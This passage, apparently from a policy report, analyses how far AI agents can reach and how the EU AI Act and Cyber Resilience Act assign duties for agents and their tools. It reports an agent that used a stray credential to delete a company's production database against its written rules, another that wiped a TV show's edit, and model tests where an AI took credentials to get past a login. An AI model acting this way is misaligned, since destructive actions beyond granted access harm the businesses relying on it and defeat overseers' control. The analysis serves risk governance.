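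The forum thread also shows that the missing delay was dangerous for people as well as agents. But Railway had reason to expect more agents. In January, Railway's *Changelog #0272* (2026) introduced an add-on that helped coding agents use its service, and Crane says the company was promoting its own MCP server the day before the deletion. The software expert Herb Sutter wrote in *Poll* that he was regularly hearing reports from several industries of agents unexpectedly deleting production data.

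### What an inventory would have recorded

A list of the agent's declared tools would not have revealed the danger. It would have included a code editor and a terminal, where the agent types commands, but not Railway, because nobody had connected it. The agent could reach the database because its terminal could send requests over the internet and a file it could read contained a working key. An inventory of what an agent can reach has to include such keys, what each one gives access to, and what damage would be permanent.

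| Item | List of declared tools | Inventory of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to act | Code editor, terminal | The same, plus the terminal's access to the internet |
| Credentials the agent can read | None | A Railway token in a file unrelated to the task |
| Purpose of the token | None | Adding and removing web domains |
| Scope of the token | None | Everything in the account, including production |
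| Actions with no undo | None | Deleting a volume through the API, along with its backups |

The token's purpose and its scope need separate entries in the inventory. If PocketOS had recorded only the purpose, "web domains", the token would have looked harmless. PocketOS could have found the file on its own, perhaps with free software that detects exposed keys. But it needed information from Railway to fill in the scope, so the quality of a deployer's inventory depends on what its suppliers disclose.

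A quick test can sometimes identify a token with broad access. Railway's *Public API*, part of its current documentation, includes a harmless request that returns the account holder's name and email address. Tokens for a single workspace or project cannot make this request, so a token that can is probably a broad one. A complete inventory takes more work, because keys can also be in saved logins and in the settings of other programs. The inventory should record where each key is but not the key itself, so that anyone who steals the inventory does not also get the keys.

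This is still necessary after connecting an official tool. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that this makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That can hold only for requests that go through the server. If the old token is still in the file, an agent with a terminal can use it to bypass the server, and the tool list would show only the safer route.

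The invoice firm could have the same problem. Suppose the computer that runs its agent also has an old payroll script that contains a bank key. If the agent can read files and run commands, it can use that key, and the EUR 10,000 limit on its payment tool would not apply.

In other cases, an ordinary list of access would be enough. In October 2026, an agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a TV show from a production server. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, the agent had been given access to that server, so anyone who looked at its permissions could have seen the danger.

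### The exposed token and the unsafe defaults

Many people blamed PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. A Railway customer, sungkhum, raised the incident on the company's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another user replied that anyone without a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Cooper told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions.

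The word "granted" is misleading if Crane's account is right, because PocketOS made the token for another job and the agent found it. Abdelwahab largely supports Crane on this, writing that Railway's process did not make the right choice of token obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane answered his critics by asking whether a driver is at fault for an accident because the airbags he paid for did not exist. The comparison works for the missing delay, since customers who used the website had that protection, but less well for the backups, because Railway's documentation described their weakness.

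The case against the suppliers rests mainly on Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token gave full control, and Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed. Abdelwahab is right, but the narrower tokens might not have helped. Railway's dashboard offers three kinds, which cover an account, a workspace or one environment of a project, and none is limited to certain actions. If PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, even the narrowest suitable token would have given access to the production environment, and apparently the power to delete its volumes.

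Other companies already offered finer control. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes an equally irreversible deletion, but the token must have a specific permission for volumes. Twilio's *Restricted API Keys is now in GA* (2025) announced keys with individually chosen permissions four months before the PocketOS incident. Railway still had no read-only tokens in August 2026, according to the accepted answer to dimau's question in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The product that Cooper promoted after the incident does not provide this control either. Railway's *Guardrails* lists three policies, on web domains, network connections and sources of code, and none covers deletion.

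Railway's best defence is that its customers' automated scripts rely on the API to carry out commands immediately, and would stop working if someone had to type a confirmation, as Crane proposed. But a delayed deletion needs no confirmation, and Railway had already built one for its website. It extended the delay to the API within about a week of the incident. The change has a small drawback, since Railway's support system told one customer in August that nobody could shorten the 48-hour delay (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026).

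Railway should bear the larger share of the blame. It knew how the command worked, its process encouraged the overly broad token, and it could protect every customer with one modest change. PocketOS also made two serious mistakes. It left a key where an agent could read it, and it kept no recent backup elsewhere. Cursor's share is harder to judge without knowing how PocketOS had set up approvals.

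PocketOS had also given its agent explicit safety rules, but they did not prevent the deletion. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. The essay responds to the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who objects to treating AI agents as independent actors. Crane wants the services that agents call to enforce the limits, since a model may ignore an instruction. Delaying deletions works well as such a limit if someone notices in time. A delay would have helped the invoice firm less, because a bank can hold a suspicious payment for two days but nobody can recover the bank details of 3,000 customers once they have leaked.

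## The EU AI Act: who must assess an agent whose tools change

PocketOS and the invoice firm both ran agents that could do more than anyone had assessed. The European Union's main law on assessing AI systems is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and lawmakers adopted in 2024. It sets few requirements for most AI systems but many for "high-risk" ones, such as systems that rank job applicants.

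The Act has no separate rules for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and does not explain there what happens when an agent's tools change.

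### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, as many medical devices are, or a safety part of such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education or judging whether a person is creditworthy.

Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's risk classification depends heavily on its use. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one with the same design that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. They class an agent that reads invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The invoice agent is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it can send EUR 10,000 without approval.

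Most of the Act's duties concerning what an agent can reach apply only to high-risk systems. Suppose, then, that the vendor also sells a hiring agent, which the Act classes as high-risk. The agent reads job applications from the firm's mailbox, uses the same converter to turn CVs into text, and ranks the candidates.

The European Commission interprets these categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Under the draft, a general-purpose agent is high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and all other relevant material, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. However, foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of a system's purpose, according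 to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026).

WSGR Data Advisor also reports that the draft treats several AI systems as one when the output of each influences a decision. If a separate agent summarised CVs for the hiring agent, the two would count as a single high-risk system. An ordinary converter is not an AI system, so this rule would not clearly cover it. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* notes that human involvement does not change the classification, so the firm could not avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee confirm each ranking.

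The draft guidelines are not binding and cover only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on how to comply will follow. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Older papers, including that of Nannini and colleagues, give the original start date of August 2026. The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Council gave its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

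One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements once the EU's Official Journal lists that standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

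### What the vendor and the firm must do

The Act divides duties among the model provider, the provider of the AI system and the deployer. For the hiring agent, the vendor is the system provider and the firm is the deployer. Before selling the agent, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Nannini and colleagues expect most vendors of Annex III systems to do this themselves, since only the biometric systems in that annex need an outside assessor.

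Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risks throughout the agent's life, with regular reviews, and to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. It covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through the agent's design or through technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this leaves out harms that emerge only once an agent is in use. This concern applies more strongly to unexpected behaviour by the model than to tools, because a vendor can design its agent to accept only listed tools in fixed versions and to run the converter without an internet connection. A vendor that does neither can hardly argue that it had no reasonable way to reduce the risk.

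Article 15 requires the agent to withstand errors and attacks, including attempts by outsiders to change how it behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists several kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. Gardhouse and colleagues think the list fits agents poorly because it focuses on tampering at particular points, while an attacker can combine actions that each look harmless.

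Prompt injection fits the list fairly well. The altered converter is a harder case because it gave the model a correct text while copying CVs to a stranger. The list includes confidentiality attacks, and an authority could reasonably count this as one, although the passage concerns weaknesses specific to AI.

The firm's duties under Article 26 are lighter. It must take measures to use the agent according to the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this troubling because the firm, as deployer, chooses the agent's tools and permissions and may have more control over it than anyone else. They also point out that the vendor must design ways for people to oversee the agent, but the firm has no clear duty to implement complex oversight measures.

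However, the duty to follow instructions could be effective where the measure is simple. If the instructions tell the firm to connect only the tools on the vendor's list, an employee who adds another may put the firm in breach of Article 26. The vendor could thus make the limits of its own assessment binding on the firm without negotiating a special contract. This would require specific instructions and an agent that cannot add tools by itself.

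### Why model providers test with sample tools

The Act's strictest duties for model providers apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. A model generally falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the Commission designates it. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated. The provider of such a model must evaluate it and reduce any risk of serious harm across the EU.

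The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. They write that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can do so.

Under the Code, a provider must test its model inside larger systems with tools, as well as on single questions. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues describe testers watching whether an agent starts to take unintended actions during a long task, such as managing customers' requests.

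The provider chooses the tools for these tests because it cannot know which ones a deployer will connect later. It does much of the testing before release, when many of the agents that will use the model do not exist yet.

Testing every arrangement would be impossible anyway. Nannini and colleagues note that *k* tools used over *n* steps allow up to *k*ⁿ paths. Four tools over five steps give 1,024 paths, and twenty tools over ten steps give about ten trillion.

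The tests are also aimed at harms far larger than the theft of EUR 60,000 from one firm. The Code names four risks that every provider of such a model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. A model provider could follow the Code fully without learning anything about the converter.

Tests with sample tools are still useful, because some of a model's behaviors carry over to any agent built on it. Before the PocketOS incident, for example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 had found that the model sometimes took credentials to get past a login. Model providers must give agent providers enough information for a "good understanding" of a model's abilities and limits. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty too vague. A model provider could report good general performance with a few broad caveats, and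 the agent provider would have little power to demand more.

The agent provider must therefore do its own testing. Nannini and colleagues stress that its duty to manage risk extends beyond what the model's documentation discloses. But connecting tools to a model does not give the agent provider the model provider's duties. Under Commission guidelines, a company takes on those duties only if it trains the model further, using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

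### When the firm becomes the provider

A deployer can take over the vendor's duties by changing the agent. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of that article with the Omnibus amendments, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the hiring agent.
- It makes a substantial modification to the hiring agent, which stays high-risk.
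- It changes the purpose of the invoice agent so that the agent becomes high-risk, for example by using it to rank job applicants.

The firm would become the invoice agent's provider only if it changed the agent's purpose. Connecting a second bank account, or a tool that publishes files on the internet, would greatly extend what the agent can reach, but it would not make the agent high-risk or the firm its provider.

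Once the firm becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system. A company with 200 employees would then need its own risk management and conformity assessment for software it did not write. The vendor must therefore help, and the Digital Omnibus specified how. The vendor must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the firm about known limitations and ways the agent fails, and give it targeted technical access, including for testing.

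This rule could help greatly with agents whose tools change, because it lets the firm combine the vendor's knowledge of the agent with its own knowledge of the tools. A vendor that knows its agent cannot detect a change in a tool's behaviour must tell the firm. But this duty begins only once the firm has become the provider, and the firm needs the information before it connects the tool.

The rule also excuses a vendor from helping if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception is large because vendors of ordinary office agents have a strong incentive to include such a term in their contracts. It is fair to a vendor that never intended its invoice software to judge job applicants, but the firm that changes the system must then do a difficult assessment alone.

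It is not yet clear how much a vendor must do to meet this condition. The Commission's draft guidelines reject bare disclaimers for classification purposes, and it would be consistent to reject them here too. As worded, the exception does not cover the hiring agent, which is already high-risk, so its vendor would have to help a firm that substantially modified the agent by adding a tool.

### Tool authors and registries

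The converter's author is neither a model provider, a system provider nor a deployer. Article 25 affects tool authors mainly through its fourth paragraph, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies tools for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The vendor of the hiring agent could use the agreement to require notice of each new version of a commercial converter and time to test it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

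The requirement for a written agreement does not apply to people who offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence. Without that exemption, a volunteer might have to negotiate with every company that used the converter in a high-risk product, and many volunteers would probably stop publishing. The provider can also read the source code, which partly makes up for the missing agreement. But if the converter runs on its author's computers, the provider cannot check that the published code is the code in use. The exemption applies regardless of what the tool can do with people's data.

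Dynamic tool discovery creates a problem even with commercial tools. Nannini and colleagues point out that a vendor cannot have an agreement with the supplier of a tool that nobody knew about at the time of the conformity assessment. They conclude that tool providers fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that its preamble only encourages them to cooperate. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the "thorniest" part of a wider problem: several parties shape what an agent does, and none of them sees all the risks.

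Registries have even fewer duties under the Act. A catalogue that stores only descriptions and links does not clearly supply the tools it lists. An ordinary converter is also not an AI system, so listing one does not make the registry a distributor of AI systems. The nine registries that accepted OX Security's test entry probably had no duty under the Act to examine it. A marketplace that sells tools directly to the vendor would be more likely to have the duties of a supplier.

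There is a good argument for leaving most of the responsibility with the system provider. The vendor of the hiring agent is responsible for the agent's safety even without a contract with the converter's author, so it has a reason to choose tools carefully.

The arrangement works badly when only the tool's supplier knows the fact that matters. Railway knew its tokens could delete storage volumes. Even if the PocketOS agent had been high-risk, the Act would probably not have required Railway to warn Cursor, because nobody had selected Railway as a tool for the agent.

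### When a new tool is a substantial modification

A high-risk agent that is changed after its sale counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment if the change meets both conditions in Article 3(23), as quoted in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026). The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment. The second is that the change either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed.

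*Update Opacity* (2026) describes a special rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Nannini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to tools. If an agent chooses tools from a documented catalogue and the provider has tested and assessed that behaviour, the choice was foreseen and needs no new assessment. They are much less sure about an agent that extends its scope by combining tools in unexpected ways or builds up a memory that gradually changes what it does.

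The two-part definition gives different results for different changes to the hiring agent:

| Change | Did the vendor foresee it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent selects the converter from its documented list | Yes | No substantial modification |
| An employee connects a tool that is not on the list | No, unless the vendor assessed that kind of tool | A substantial modification if it affects compliance; the firm then becomes the provider |
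| The agent finds and connects a new tool while running | Perhaps, if the vendor assessed discovery within fixed limits | Unclear, including who made the change |
| The converter begins to copy files but keeps its name and description | No | Compliance suffers, but neither the vendor nor the firm has changed anything |

The last case shows that the definition fits tools on other people's computers awkwardly. It is more natural to treat the altered converter as a security failure under Article 15, for which the vendor would have to answer, than to treat its author, a thief, as the provider. Read literally, though, Article 25 might make the author the provider, because it covers any third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

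The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, does not settle the matter. According to Nannini and colleagues, it treats a software update as a substantial modification if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changes or grows, and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. The converter's new version clearly increased the hazard. But nobody supplied the agent a second time, so it is doubtful whether the third condition is met. Nannini and colleagues explain that the test suits separate updates better than a system that changes continuously.

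Much also depends on how broadly a vendor may "foresee" new tools. If it could write that the agent may use any tool in a public registry, almost no change would need a new assessment. But if it had to name every tool and version, even a routine security fix might raise the question of whether a new assessment was needed. A sensible middle course would be to assess a class of tools defined by firm limits. The vendor of the hiring agent could allow any converter that runs on the firm's own machine, has no internet connection and can read only the file it receives. It could then test what the worst converter within those limits might do. A new converter that met the limits would be meaningfully foreseen, but one on a remote server would not, because it would fall outside them.

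The Commission has not said whether it would accept this. The Act requires it to publish guidance on substantial modification but, as Nannini and colleagues note, sets no timetable. They also found in early 2026 that the draft technical standards did not cover dynamic tool discovery, agents that delegate work to other agents, or memory that builds up between sessions. However, the draft quality management standard let a provider treat changes from learning that it documented in advance as planned maintenance, and a vendor could adapt that method for changes to tools.

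The uncertainty may also discourage firms from reporting new tools, since a firm that reports one may have to take over the provider's duties but may never have to explain itself if it keeps quiet. Automatic records of the tools in use would make new connections harder to conceal, because neither the firm nor the provider would have to rely on an employee to report them.

### The inventory, and agents that drift

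Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's first task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They propose determining which laws apply by asking whether each tool in the catalogue processes personal data, connects to a smart product, publishes on a platform or works in a regulated sector. The inventory is their advice on how to comply, and the Act does not impose a duty by that name, but a provider could hardly manage an agent's risks without knowing what the agent can do.

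Their method would have missed the danger at PocketOS because it starts from the agent's catalogue of tools, and Railway was not in that catalogue. Only the deployer can search its own files for stray keys. The vendor's inventory therefore needs a matching one from the deployer, but Article 26 does not clearly require the deployer to make one unless the vendor's instructions do.

Nannini and colleagues recommend that the provider save dated snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies to track changes. They also recommend comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and having a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. Regular snapshots that included version numbers would show added tools and installed updates, but not a change on a remote server.

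Nannini and colleagues claim that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if nobody can trace how their behaviour drifts, and call this "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk". The timing was wrong even in April 2026, because the high-risk requirements were not due to apply until August. The Omnibus has since moved them to December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, these requirements do not stop a vendor from selling such an agent.

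The substance of the claim is stronger. If the vendor of the hiring agent cannot tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, then even with good intentions it cannot show that its accuracy figures still hold or determine whether a substantial modification has taken place.

But the claim depends heavily on the word "untraceable", and Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that found ways to measure drift in systems of several agents. Later in the paper, they also take the milder position that a provider need not have solved the problems of auditing agents and controlling their tools before sale, if it has identified the risks, documented its countermeasures and set up monitoring to detect when they fall short. This position fits the Act better, because Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" and Article 9 is limited to what a provider can reasonably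 do.

A vendor can also avoid much of the drift by fixing the list of tools, pinning their versions and clearing the agent's memory between tasks. The hiring agent would lose little, because it needs only a few tools and no memory of past applicants. The claim is most convincing for agents that freely search for new tools and keep a lasting memory, and a vendor would be unwise to sell such an agent for hiring.

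But monitoring for drift would not have caught the altered converter, because the agent's own behaviour stayed the same. To catch it, the vendor would also have had to check the converter or monitor where it sent data.

### What follows for the invoice agent

The vendor of the invoice agent has no duty under Articles 9 and 15 to assess the converter, and the firm has no duty under Article 26 to monitor the agent. This is true whether the converter came with the agent, an employee added it or the agent found it while running. For the hiring agent, which of these happened could determine who has to do a new conformity assessment.

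The rules that still apply do not require anyone to list the agent's tools or to reassess the agent when its tools change. The Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2026, so a supplier who exchanges emails with the agent should learn that the agent is an AI system. The model provider keeps its duties because they depend on the model rather than on what the firm uses it for. National authorities can also examine a system that its provider has classed as not high-risk.

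The PocketOS agent would have been in a similar position. Nannini and colleagues list no high-risk duties for ordinary coding agents, even though such an agent can delete a company's data in seconds.

The Act reasonably regulates hiring more strictly than invoicing. A job applicant has no say in which software a company uses, while the firm chose its own agent and can negotiate with the vendor. Requiring a full conformity assessment for every office agent would also heavily burden small companies. But the firm's 3,000 customers had no say either, and the agent's access to their bank details did not affect its classification. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act because new tools and permissions can make an agent much more dangerous without adding to anyone's duties.

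The Act also would not help the firm recover its EUR 60,000. Authorities can impose fines and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act gives individuals no right to sue. The firm and its customers would have to rely on other laws.

The firm's legal duties could change even if the agent gained no new tools. Suppose that in 2028 an employee asks the invoice agent to use individual customers' payment records to decide who may buy on credit. The agent would then be judging people's creditworthiness, and the firm would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would then have to complete a conformity assessment, and the vendor could refuse to help if its terms had clearly ruled out changing the agent into a high-risk system. The agent would still have the same four tools and the same credentials, so an inventory that recorded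 only what the agent could reach would show no change.

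## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: listing software components

Under the AI Act, the vendor of the invoice agent has few duties, because paying bills is not a high-risk use. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, applies regardless of whether a product's use is high-risk. It covers commercial products that connect to a device or network, including nearly all modern software, except in a few sectors such as medical devices and cars. It requires the maker to list the product's components.

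The European Commission's page *Cyber Resilience Act* says that makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026 and that the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. The Commission's guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use it as their reference point.

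Nannini and colleagues' table of agent types mentions the Act for coding agents, whose work may end up inside other products, but not for agents that process invoices. The invoice entry seems incomplete, because an invoice agent that a firm installs on its own computers is also a software product.

### What the vendor must do

The Act places most duties on the manufacturer. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) defines the manufacturer as whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The invoice agent's manufacturer is therefore its vendor, even though another company trained the model and a stranger wrote the converter.

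Article 13(2) requires the vendor to assess the product's cybersecurity risks. The March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains that the vendor cannot use its own risk tolerance as the standard, leave a serious danger in place because removing it would cost too much, or pass the risk on to its customers. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, gives the example that a manual telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks does not replace a login on the control interface. By the same reasoning, telling the firm to connect only trustworthy tools would not excuse an agent that lets every new tool read all its files.

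Article 13(5) requires due diligence on components from third parties "so that those components do not compromise the cybersecurity" of the product, in the wording that SpringLex reproduces. Recital 34 of the Act lists four checks, and expects a manufacturer to consider one or more of them depending on the risk:

- whether the component has a CE mark, by which its maker declares that it meets EU rules
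- whether it receives regular security updates
- whether public databases list known vulnerabilities in it
- whether it passes additional security tests.

The free converter would have no CE mark. It would probably have passed the second and third checks on the day the vendor chose it, since its author was updating it and nobody had reported a problem. Only tests could show what a version does, and the vendor would need to test each new version before shipping it. A more useful starting point in the Commission's draft is to work out what the product needs from the component and then verify that. The invoice agent needs text from a scan, and a vendor that wrote this down would notice that the converter needs no internet connection.

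If the vendor finds a vulnerability in the converter, Article 13(6) requires it to tell the converter's maintainer and share any fix it has developed. The European Commission's draft guidance limits this duty to flaws in the component itself, in the version the vendor uses. It excludes flaws that arise only when the component is combined with other code, though it encourages manufacturers to share what they learn about how the component behaves in combination. This is a significant gap for agents, because their tools can each work as intended and still do harm together. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that under the final guidance a manufacturer need not report a flaw that the maintainer already knows about. This exception sensibly covers cases where the component's author planted the flaw.

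Since September, the vendor has also had to report vulnerabilities in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect the product's security. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notification.

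The vendor must also inform affected users, which would help the invoice firm most. A warning that the converter was copying files could have led the firm to stop the agent before the forged invoices arrived. According to SCHUTZWERK, the reporting duties cover products already on the market and continue after vendor support ends.

However, the deadlines start only when the vendor is reasonably certain of the problem, so they may never start for a vendor that never examines the converter. Addleshaw Goddard adds that a flaw in a third-party component requires a report only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. If the converter had stolen files only from other vendors' customers, this vendor would have had to deal with the flaw but not report it to the authorities.

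### A component list for the invoice agent

Annex I of the Act requires the vendor to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the components that the product uses directly. Suppose the converter came with the agent. A shortened SBOM might contain these entries, with invented names and versions:

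| Component | Version | Supplier | Used by | Must the SBOM include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mail-connector | 2.1.0 | The vendor | The agent | Yes |
| ledger-connector | 1.7.3 | Accounting software company | The agent | Yes |
| payment-connector | 4.0.2 | Payment company | The agent | Yes |
| doc-converter | 1.4.2 | Individual author | The agent | Yes |
| pdf-reader | 0.9.7 | Another individual author | doc-converter | No, it is one level down |

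A full SBOM usually adds licences, package identifiers and a digital fingerprint of each component. The list becomes useful when somebody publishes a warning. If a security company reports that doc-converter 1.4.2 copies files, the vendor can search its SBOMs and find every affected product within minutes. The SBOM helps much less in discovering the problem, because the entry for a harmful version looks just like the entry for a harmless one.

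The SBOM also leaves out much of what the agent can reach. The entry for the payment connector does not show that the agent can send EUR 10,000 without approval, or which bank account it uses. If the converter runs on its author's computers, the product contains only the code that calls it, so the SBOM might list that code but not the converter. Tools that an employee adds later, or that the agent finds during use, are missing because they were not part of the product when the vendor made the list. An SBOM for Cursor, the program PocketOS's agent ran in, would have listed Cursor's own components but not the Railway token in one of PocketOS's files.

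The firm may never see the SBOM. Recital 77 lets the vendor keep it private, although national authorities can ask for it. Vendors have some reason for secrecy, since a list of components can help attackers find weak ones. But a confidential copy for paying customers would carry little of that risk, and the firm could ask for one in its contract. The firm could then check the list against public warnings itself instead of waiting for the vendor.

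### When the tool or the agent runs elsewhere

The Act counts a product's "remote data processing" as part of the product if it meets two conditions in Article 3(2). The product must need the processing to perform one of its functions, and the software must be designed and developed by the manufacturer or under its responsibility. The European Commission's draft interprets the second condition as including software that a supplier builds solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, but not a ready-made service that the manufacturer licenses.

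If the vendor runs its own cloud service to store the agent's settings, that service is therefore part of the product. The product does not include a converter that runs on its author's computers, or the language model if the agent uses the model provider's standard online service.

The vendor still has to deal with both. Under the draft, a manufacturer should treat an outside service that its product needs much like a component, by assessing the risks, building protections into the product and exercising similar due diligence. According to SCHUTZWERK, the final guidance takes the same approach to third-party storage. Under the draft, the technical documentation should also describe any reliance on outside cloud services, so an authority that asked for the documentation could learn about a remote converter that the SBOM omits.

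The draft is much more lenient about later changes to such a service. Even a major change should not count as a substantial modification of the product, because the manufacturer does not control it. The Commission encourages manufacturers to have their suppliers tell them about changes, and notes that manufacturers may then need to revise their risk assessment. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance says that an update to the product itself may be a substantial modification if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in ways the risk assessment did not foresee. So an update that connected the agent to a new remote converter could require a new conformity assessment, but under the draft's rule a complete rewrite of that converter by its author would not, although it could be far more dangerous.

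A tool that the agent finds while running is harder to classify. In the draft's example, a phone must be able to connect to a 5G network, but its maker need not investigate the operator because the network is only a channel. A converter, unlike a network, processes the data it receives and returns text that the agent acts on. The vendor would therefore have a weak case if it argued that its agent's function is likewise to connect to tools, and that the tools are somebody else's responsibility. Even if that argument worked for each tool, the vendor chose to build the discovery feature, so it would have to assess that feature's risks and limit them in the product.

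An agent that the firm uses only through a web browser is usually outside the Act. This was unclear for some time. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the recitals appeared to exclude online services while other wording in the Act could include them. Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the final guidance, software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses is not a product. Browser extensions and apps that the user installs are products.

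The vendor could therefore sell the same invoice agent, with the same access to the bank account, in two forms and need an SBOM for only one. If the vendor added a small desktop program to collect scans from the firm's folders, that program would be a product, and the vendor's own cloud software behind it would become part of the product.

The EU drew the line here because a separate network security directive, NIS 2, already covers cloud services. But according to recital 12, NIS 2 applies only to cloud companies that are at least medium-sized. A small start-up that offers its agent only online could fall outside both laws, and many new agents come from small start-ups.

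### Free software and unpaid authors

The converter's author has no duties under the Act if he is an individual who publishes it for free and makes no other money from it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, reports that an individual's free version stays outside the Act even if the same person also sells a paid version. Whoever controls the development and releases of open-source software is responsible for it, so people who only contribute code have no responsibility.

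An author can become a manufacturer without charging for the software, for example by using it to sell other services or by requiring users' personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. Recital 15 treats donations that exceed the author's costs as a possible sign of commercial activity, unless the author does not intend to make a profit. According to Orrick, the final guidance is more lenient and does not treat a donation link as showing an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. Donations that amount to a price for access may still show that intention.

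The Act places light duties on open-source software stewards. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures that they remain viable. *Cyber Resilience Act*, by the software company noze, lists the duties as documenting a cybersecurity policy, handling and disclosing vulnerabilities, and cooperating with authorities. Authorities cannot fine stewards, and stewards cannot put a CE mark on the software.

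An organisation that maintains MCP's official software kits might qualify as a steward. It would then have to handle vulnerabilities in the kits, but it could still say that a risky default is intended behaviour, as Anthropic did in its dispute with OX Security.

Registries have even fewer duties. Under recital 20, merely hosting software in an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market. A registry becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a business.

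The EU made these exemptions to encourage open-source development, which supports research and innovation, and because volunteers could not meet a manufacturer's obligations. Article 25(4) of the AI Act and the EU's product liability rules make similar exceptions. The company that builds free software into a commercial product checks the software instead, which is fair because it earns money from the product and chooses the components.

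But this works only if such a company stands between the author and the user. With agents, that depends on how the tool arrived:

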